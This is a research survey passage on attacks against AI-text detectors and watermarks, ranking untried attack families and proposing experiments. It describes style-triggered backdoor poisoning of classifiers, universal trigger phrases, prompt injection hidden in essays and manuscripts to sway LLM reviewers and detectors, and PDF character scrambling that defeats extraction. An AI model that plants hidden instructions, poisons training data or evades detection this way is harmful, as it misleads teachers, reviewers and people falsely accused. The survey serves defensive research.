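It is less clear whether Google watermarks text from the Gemini API. Information Age reported in August 2026 that Google watermarks most of the text it generates. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, quotes a Google page that mentions only the Gemini app and website. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, mentions SynthID but doesn't settle whether API text carries it.

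Carmona and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID, so the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use could be easier or harder to forge.

A watermark can also mislead without being forged. Anthropic says that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that translations by Claude carry it. Someone who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will hand in watermarked English. The test would correctly show that Claude chose the English words, but a teacher could easily conclude, wrongly, that Claude wrote the essay.

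### Who could make a false accusation

The person accused may be a student, a colleague or a competitor. Someone who forges a watermark may instead target the AI company, to make its model appear to have written something defamatory. Milis and colleagues also mention that companies might fake a watermark as evidence of compliance. The attacks vary widely in the access they require.

| Attack | What the accuser needs |
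|---|---|
| Add invisible characters | The file, before the detector reads it |
| Add a passage that detectors flag | Permission to edit the document |
| Plant a paraphrase in a retrieval store | A copy of the text and an account with the provider |
| Learn a watermark and write with it | Hundreds or thousands of watermarked texts, and a weak enough design |
| Change a few words of watermarked text | One watermarked text |
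| Raise a text's watermark score step by step | A detector that returns precise scores |

A teacher or an editor already has the access that the first three attacks require. The first two leave traces that the writer can find by comparing the submitted file with an earlier draft. The third leaves a trace only in the model provider's records, so a student would need the provider's cooperation to prove that the essay went into the model before the paraphrase came out.

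## Attack families still largely untried in December 2026

Most of the attacks so far change a finished text or the way a model writes it. Researchers have paid much less attention to the detector's training data, the file that carries the text and the instructions a language model follows when it acts as a detector. A shortage of papers isn't a good enough reason to write one, though. A new direction is worth the effort if it passes three tests:

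1. Someone with a motive could get the access the attack needs.
2. Published results don't already predict the outcome.
3. A defender could act on the finding.

Another word-substitution attack on Fast-DetectGPT would fail the second test, for example, because RAFT has already cut that detector's AUROC to zero.

Poisoning, optimised universal triggers and hidden instructions appear untried on detectors, based on the searches of arXiv and the web described below. The searches did not specifically cover attacks on files, on detectors that judge ideas, or on mixed and non-English text. It is safer to call these attacks thinly studied, because each has at least one relevant published result.

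### Poisoning and backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the detector's training data that share some feature, the trigger, and all carry the same label. The trained detector then gives that label to any text with the trigger and behaves normally otherwise, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives the example of an abuse filter trained on harmless messages containing the string "qb". The filter learns to label messages with "qb" as harmless, so an abuser can add the string to any message to get it through.

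A strange string is easy to find and delete, so their own attack uses a writing style as the trigger:

1. The attacker picks a style and a target label, such as biblical English and "positive".
2. GPT-3.5 rewrites ordinary training texts in that style, with content that fits the label. An annotator who checks the labels will find them correct.
3. If the attacker knows what type of model the victim uses, they train a clean copy and keep the rewrites it is least inclined to give the target label. A text that is easy to classify by its content gives the victim no reason to learn the style.

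The attack targeted RoBERTa, which also underlies many trained detectors. About 69 poisoned film reviews, equal to 1% of the training data, made it label 92% of negative reviews in biblical style as positive, even without the third step. Inserting a fixed sentence instead of using biblical style worked 19% of the time.

The next table gives success rates in percent with the third step included. For the "plain rewriting" columns, GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts with no style specified.

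| Task | Biblical style | Plain rewriting | Plain rewriting, after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.7 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| Abusive posts | 99.9 | 85.4 | 20.6 |
| Toxic statements | 99.0 | 50.3 | 15.5 |
| News topics | 99.9 | 96.1 | 32.7 |

The classifiers had learned to recognise GPT-3.5's ordinary phrasing, although their task was to classify text by sentiment, abuse or topic. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) also used machine rewriting as the trigger and reported an average success rate of 97.35%.

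The defence in the last column retrains the model with added "antidotes", which are texts in the attacker's style with a different label. It beat most of the older defences tested, but the defender must first have noticed the attack and collected examples.

Later triggers are harder to notice. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reduced the trigger to a single trait, such as casual slang. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on film reviews. Human judges failed to spot the poison 64% of the time, compared with 22% for an inserted sentence.

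Nobody seems to have tried a backdoor or poisoning attack on a detector of machine text. Seven searches, five on arXiv and two on the web, for terms such as "backdoor", "poisoning", "poisoned detector", "training-time attack" and "contaminated human corpus" found no such study. The closest study is *Where the Devil Hides*, which plants backdoors in deepfake detectors through third-party training data. Even TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, left out styles as triggers in text, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

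There are two reasons to expect detectors to differ from other classifiers. First, a defender can look for signs that a sentiment classifier relies on style, because it shouldn't. A detector is supposed to use style, so a planted link between a style and the label "human" looks like something it should learn. Second, the labels are harder to check, because an annotator can see that a review is positive but can't reliably tell that a webpage is human-written.

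If a developer collects recent web pages and assumes that people wrote them, an attacker only has to publish machine text in the chosen style online. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) prevents this by using no human text from after ChatGPT's release, but a detector restricted to old text has no examples of how people write now.

Some developers take labels from another detector instead. Rajendhran and colleagues trained on about 842,000 web documents that Pangram had labelled. An attacker who got styled machine text past Pangram, and into the web collection they sampled, would have given their detectors wrong labels. The attacker might not need to plant a large share of the documents. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* describes an Anthropic study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. That would be 0.03% of this training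 set, while 1% would be more than 8,000 documents. It is unknown whether a fixed number would also be enough for a detector.

A detector has already acquired something close to a backdoor by accident. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined the DetectRL benchmark and found that 94.7% of its texts by one Claude model began with a stock opening such as "Here is". They trained a RoBERTa detector on the Claude portion, then added the same stock sentence to the start of 560 human texts. The detector flagged 492 of them as machine-generated. After they removed the stock phrases from the training data, a new detector flagged 16.

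Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The first detector was 99.9% accurate on unattacked text because the test data contained the same openings. But the accident doesn't show that a small amount of poisoned data would work, since nearly all the machine-written examples contained the trigger.

A style can also evade a detector without any poisoning, and any experiment has to allow for that. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), a contest entry, grammatical tricks fooled a retrained detector at most 2.5% of the time, but machine text in early-twentieth-century English continued to evade detection. Retraining the detector on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, slightly raised that text's success rate, to 84.6%. The researchers think such text succeeds because it lies outside anything the detector was calibrated on. The detector may also have learned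 from genuine old prose labeled "human" that old-fashioned prose is human, which is how a backdoor with correct labels works.

To separate these effects, a researcher could train a RoBERTa detector several times on 100,000 texts, with 10, 100 or 1,000 machine texts in a chosen style mislabelled as human. A detector trained without mislabelled texts would show how well the style evades detection by itself. Another, trained on equally many mislabelled texts in ordinary prose, would show whether the style matters or only the wrong labels. A detector like the one in *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) would also be worth testing. It treats machine text as a compact cluster and human writing as whatever falls outside it, so false human examples may affect it less.

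The measure would be the share of styled machine texts that the detector catches at a 1% false positive rate. If 100 planted texts cut that share from above 90% to below 50% and left results on other text unchanged, developers would have good reason to stop treating recent web text as human by default. If the attack needed several thousand planted texts, routine screening would probably be enough.

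### One phrase for any text

The universal triggers of 2019, short phrases that mislead a model on any text, were gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* filters candidates by part of speech and favours likely wording, and its more natural phrases still cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. Training against the triggers raised accuracy on negative reviews to 48%. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) proposes a honeypot defence instead. The defender plants weak spots in the classifier so that an attacker's search settles on them and produces a recognisable trigger.

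Two arXiv searches found no phrase optimised in this way against a detector, but they did find related attacks. *Evade ChatGPT Detectors via A Single Space* (June 2023) got ChatGPT's answers past several detectors, though not MPU, by adding one space. Lu and colleagues' SICO is also universal, but it is a prompt for the generator. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (2024) likewise searches for a reusable list of instructions, and finds that they work well on a detector trained with few prompts and less well on others. The closest is the fixed sentence that Dingfelder and Riess used, but they took it from the contaminated data and didn't need to search for it.

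A trigger's effect on a likelihood detector is easy to predict. Suppose the tokens of a machine text have an average log-probability of −2.0, the detector flags anything above −2.5, and the trigger is ten tokens at −12 each. Adding the trigger to a 100-token text lowers the average to −2.91, so the detector labels the text human. In a 1,000-token text, the average falls only to −2.10, so a trigger short enough to escape a reader's notice won't get an essay past the detector.

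Trained detectors are less predictable, because a phrase can change how the network processes the words around it. A test could search for a fluent ten-word phrase using one open detector, then add it to machine texts of 100, 300 and 1,000 words on new topics, with random ten-word phrases as the control. Adding the phrase to human texts would show whether it makes the two classes harder to tell apart or only shifts the scores of both. If one phrase halved the catch rate on 300-word texts for a detector not used in the search, copying that phrase would be the easiest evasion attack available.

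A more likely result is a phrase that works on one detector. This would still help the developer, who could trace the phrase to a quirk in the training data and remove the quirk.

### Instructions hidden in the text

General-purpose models were poor detectors in 2024, but by late 2026 the best ones rivalled Pangram in Desai and colleagues' test. A teacher can now paste an essay into a chatbot and get a verdict that is usually right. But a chatbot processes its instructions and the essay as one stream of text, which allows prompt injection, where the essay contains instructions that the chatbot may follow.

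The best evidence on hidden instructions comes from peer review. Researchers have hidden requests for praise in their manuscripts, in white or tiny letters that only software reads. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that the news organisation Nikkei found seventeen such papers. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), hidden instructions swayed reviews by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 every time. A version designed for several models succeeded 43% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

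Reviewing is a matter of opinion, and a model may be easier to sway on opinion than on fact. All three models also date from 2025 or earlier. So neither result settles how the prompted detectors of late 2026 would respond.

Three searches, two on arXiv and one on the web, found no study of hidden instructions aimed at detectors. They did find one 2023 blog post, Dubverse's *Can I hack OpenAI's ChatGPT Detector?*, about trying prompt injection against OpenAI's classifier. The classifier was an unpromising target because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to assign labels rather than follow instructions.

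Research on automatic grading offers experimental designs to copy. *Important: You should give me full credits!* (2026) compares five handwritten instructions with automated attacks and has the model grade every answer five times to average out randomness. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) adds to each essay an instruction to give it the top score. It also describes a simple protection, in which the grader's prompt can mark where the essay begins and ends and tell the model to ignore any commands inside.

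Desai and colleagues' set-up, with one document at a time and the same instructions for every model, would make a good starting point for a test on detectors. The comparison should include:

- a harmless hidden sentence of the same length, in case any odd insertion changes the verdict
- the same instruction in human texts, in case the model treats it as a sign of cheating and flags an innocent writer
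- a prompt with and without the protection described above
- a trained detector, which has no instructions to override

Answer formats are also worth comparing. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, requires models to reply with either "machine" or "human", so a model that detected tampering could not report it.

A study should record the share of machine texts caught, the share of human texts flagged and, where the format permits, how often the model mentions the hidden instruction. If hidden instructions still reversed even one in ten verdicts under a protected prompt, nobody should rely on a chatbot's verdict on a file without first removing invisible text. If they reversed fewer than one in a hundred, researchers could soon stop studying this attack.

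The instruction could also come from an accuser. Someone with access to another person's document could hide a request to call it machine-written.

Defenders have already used prompt injection. According to *IntraGuard* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICML borrowed from the technique in 2026 to catch reviewers who had broken its review policies, and rejected the submissions of 398 of them. In effect, this method uses planted instructions instead of style to detect machine text. A reviewer would evade it by stripping hidden text from the manuscript before giving it to a chatbot.

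### The file instead of the words

Detectors analyze text, but people often submit files. A PDF stores each character with its position on the page. A viewer uses that position to draw the character, regardless of its order in the file, but many extraction programs output characters in file order.

Creo (2025) exploited this difference with an attack called PDFuzz, described in *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification*. PDFuzz writes the characters into the file in a scrambled order but keeps each one's position on the page, so the page looks normal and the extracted text is nonsense. Creo tested it against ArguGPT, the RoBERTa detector for student essays, on 1,000 human and machine essays.

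| | Ordinary PDF | Scrambled PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 50.4% |
| F1 | 0.938 | 0.0 |
| Machine essays caught at 1% FPR | 73.4% | 0.2% |

An F1 of zero means the detector caught no machine essays at its usual threshold. It labelled the nonsense as human-written, much as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector did in 2020 with text containing look-alike letters.

Creo calls this complete evasion, which is true of one 2023 detector that accepts whatever text the extraction program supplies. Anyone who looked at the extracted text would see the problem immediately, and a program could reject documents with few dictionary words. Creo suggests checking the PDF's structure but expects attackers to find subtler ways of placing characters. Converting the page to an image and reading the text from that would be more reliable.

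Some of these problems can occur without an attacker. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) removed the emphasis markers from a Russian document without changing its wording. The software then separated headings from prose differently, and a confident "machine" verdict became "human" for every model to which the test applied.

It is not known whether commercial services are vulnerable, but an audit could settle this within days. An auditor would submit the same few hundred human and machine texts as plain text, as PDFs from common programs and as PDFs with altered character order. Some of the ordinary PDFs should have two columns, since that layout can also confuse text extraction. The auditor would then count how often the verdict differs between versions of the same text. A service that reported a file as unreadable would pass. If a leading service labelled altered PDFs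 of machine texts "human", teachers would have to stop trusting its verdicts on uploaded files until its developer fixed the extraction.

The same fix could cover hidden instructions. *ChatGPT* (2025) describes PhantomLint, a tool that searches PDFs and webpages for mismatches that reveal hidden content, then checks that content for instructions.

### Detectors that judge ideas

Every attack on wording depends on the detector taking the wording as input. IdeaLens instead takes an outline, which a language model writes as a list of points, each with a role such as "evaluation" and a short description.

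The detector depends much more on the content of the points than on their arrangement. Its AUROC stayed at 0.993 when the outline was shuffled or the roles were removed, but was 0.601 with only the roles. An attacker who only reorganised an essay would therefore achieve little.

Existing attacks, designed for other detectors, lower IdeaLens's detection rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. It does worse against DIPPER on one set of student essays, where it catches 77.6% of the rewrites and Pangram 4 catches 95.1%. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that DIPPER changes some of the content of those essays.

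An attack designed for IdeaLens would deliberately change the ideas in a text. The researchers' analysis suggests how. IdeaLens tends to rate points as machine-made when their details could apply to anything, when their claims go further than the evidence, or when they leave out drawbacks. It rates points as more human when they name sources a reader could look up or discuss unsolved problems. A generator could produce text with these features on request, inventing details where necessary.

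Extra detail in a plan isn't enough on its own to evade IdeaLens. When language models wrote from AI-generated plans, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of the texts, however detailed the plan was. With plans from human documents, the share fell from 94.9% when the prompt contained minimal human input to 6.8% when it contained the full outline. New content may matter more than detail. In another test, people wrote 50 stories from a model's outlines, and IdeaLens labelled 16 of the stories human. Twelve of those 16 had fantasy or speculative elements, and the 16 generally included events or details that the writer had added.

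An experiment could start from machine-written articles that IdeaLens flags and have a model revise each one in four ways: adding invented specifics, adding true specifics from supplied sources, adding the same number of generic points, and revising without adding content. It would need to measure both the share flagged at 1% FPR and the number of factual errors. If invented specifics lowered the score as much as true ones, IdeaLens would encourage fabrication, and a magazine that screened articles with it could end up publishing more falsehoods than before. If only true and relevant material lowered the score, evading IdeaLens would require better articles, and an editor might not object to that.

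The outline gives attackers a second target. A general-purpose language model writes it after reading the document, so an instruction hidden in the document could change the outline before IdeaLens receives it. The experiment on hidden instructions could also test this with little extra work.

### Mixed authorship and other languages

Mixed text raises the question of how much human writing it takes to hide the machine's. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, answer it for an idealised case. Each token comes from the machine with probability 1 − ε and from an attacker with probability ε. Let R be the largest factor by which the machine favours any token, in any context, over the human writer who most resembles it. Reliable detection is impossible if

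$$\epsilon \geq 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

If R is 1.25, an attacker who controls 20% of the tokens can make the text match the distribution of that person's writing exactly. If R is 2, the attacker needs to control 50%. Once the attacker controls that share, a longer text doesn't help the detector. This limits Chakraborty and colleagues' 2023 argument that a detector can always identify a source from enough of its text.

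The limit assumes an attacker who knows both distributions and picks every replacement perfectly. A student who adds some sentences to a ChatGPT essay does neither. R could also be very large for a real model, since a single phrase the model overuses is enough to raise it.

The paper's defence, called clipping, sets a floor under each token's score. For example, a detector that flags averages above −2.5 would catch a machine text of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −2 each. Replacing ten of those tokens with ones at −9 lowers the average to −2.7, and the text passes. With a floor of −5, the average is −2.3 and the detector still flags it. Clipping also raises the scores of human texts, so the defender has to reset the threshold. With 20% of the machine text replaced by human passages at random, clipping raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate.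 The gains on the RAID benchmark varied and were often smaller.

There is no settled verdict for a text written partly by a machine, so a test should measure how well a detector identifies the machine-written passages. That is hard even without an attack. Kirichenko's review cites a study of 1,445 jointly written texts in which the best method scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In almost half of the texts, runs of sentences by one author averaged three sentences or fewer. A useful experiment would vary the machine's share from 10% to 90% and compare machine text in solid blocks with machine sentences scattered through the document. If scattering hid the machine's sentences at every share, only a verdict on the whole document would be possible.

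Attacks in languages other than English have received little study. Macko and colleagues tested 11 of these languages, but most later attacks, including the trained rewriters, used English. Rajendhran and colleagues had models write documents in 24 languages and found that Pangram 4 and ProseLens caught only 82% to 85% of the documents, even with no attack. Results were weaker in languages with little training data, such as Tamil and Amharic. IdeaLens, which works from an English outline of the document, caught 95.3%.

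Detectors can also disagree about what makes a text look machine-written. Kirichenko had four models write Russian texts on the same tasks with different instructions, and scored the texts by four methods. Compared with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief lowered the machine score on three methods and raised it on the fourth, a language model acting as judge. An attack that lowers one detector's score could therefore raise another's.

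One could test whether robustness in English carries over to other languages by taking an attack that a strong detector withstands in English and repeating it in Russian, Tamil and Amharic. The baseline has to be unattacked text in the same language. Each test should use two thresholds, one set on human texts in that language and one set on English human texts, because a developer may use a single threshold everywhere. If the attack removed about the same share of detections in each language, English benchmarks would be a fair guide to the others. If it removed 5% in English and 50% in Tamil, researchers would have to state which language a claim of robustness covers.

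### Which to try first

The table scores each family on the three tests, in order of priority.

| Family | Plausible access? | Outcome still open? | Useful to a defender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Yes, for anyone who submits a document | Yes, for the models of late 2026 | Yes: remove hidden text, protect the prompt |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Partly: only if developers use recent web text or public datasets | Yes | Yes: restrict and check training data |
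| Attacks on files | Yes | Partly: it depends on how services extract text | Yes: read the page as displayed |
| Other languages | Yes | Partly: detection is already weaker | Yes: separate thresholds, more training data |
| Attacks on idea detectors | Yes | Yes | Partly: IdeaLens is only two months old |
| Mixed authorship | Yes | Partly: mixing weakens detection | Partly: people disagree about the right verdict |
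| Universal triggers | Partly: the search needs an open detector | Partly: open for trained detectors | Yes: find and remove quirks in the data |
| Trained rewriters | Partly: training needs many scores or a good copy | Partly: open for the leading services | Partly: retraining may not stop the next rewriter |
| Word substitution | Yes | No, for most open detectors | Partly: retraining helps, cleaning doesn't |

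Hidden instructions come first because they are the only family that passes all three tests, and the experiment needs little more than existing texts and paid access to a few models. Poisoning comes second despite the doubt about access, because a successful backdoor would affect everyone who used the detector and ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it. The audit of file handling ranks just below because the likely fix is already known, but the audit requires so few resources that there is no reason to delay it.

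The best argument against this order is that the tests give weight to uncertainty but not to how much harm an attack does now. People already pay for humanizers, and one of them got most of a set of scientific abstracts past Pangram. A poisoner has to wait for a developer to collect the planted text and retrain, which is too slow for a student with an essay due in a few days. A company that sells humanizers could wait, but it has simpler methods that already work. Hidden instructions matter only to people who ask a general-purpose model for a verdict, so a university that relies on a trained detector can ignore them.

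A university choosing a detector this year should accept that argument and spend most of its effort testing against the humanizers its students can buy. The argument is weaker for researchers. Showing that another rewriter beats OpenAI's GPT-2 detector would add almost nothing to what is known, and a convincing test against Pangram could cost tens of thousands of dollars in queries. The tests of hidden instructions and files would cost far less, and users would learn something new even if the attacks failed.
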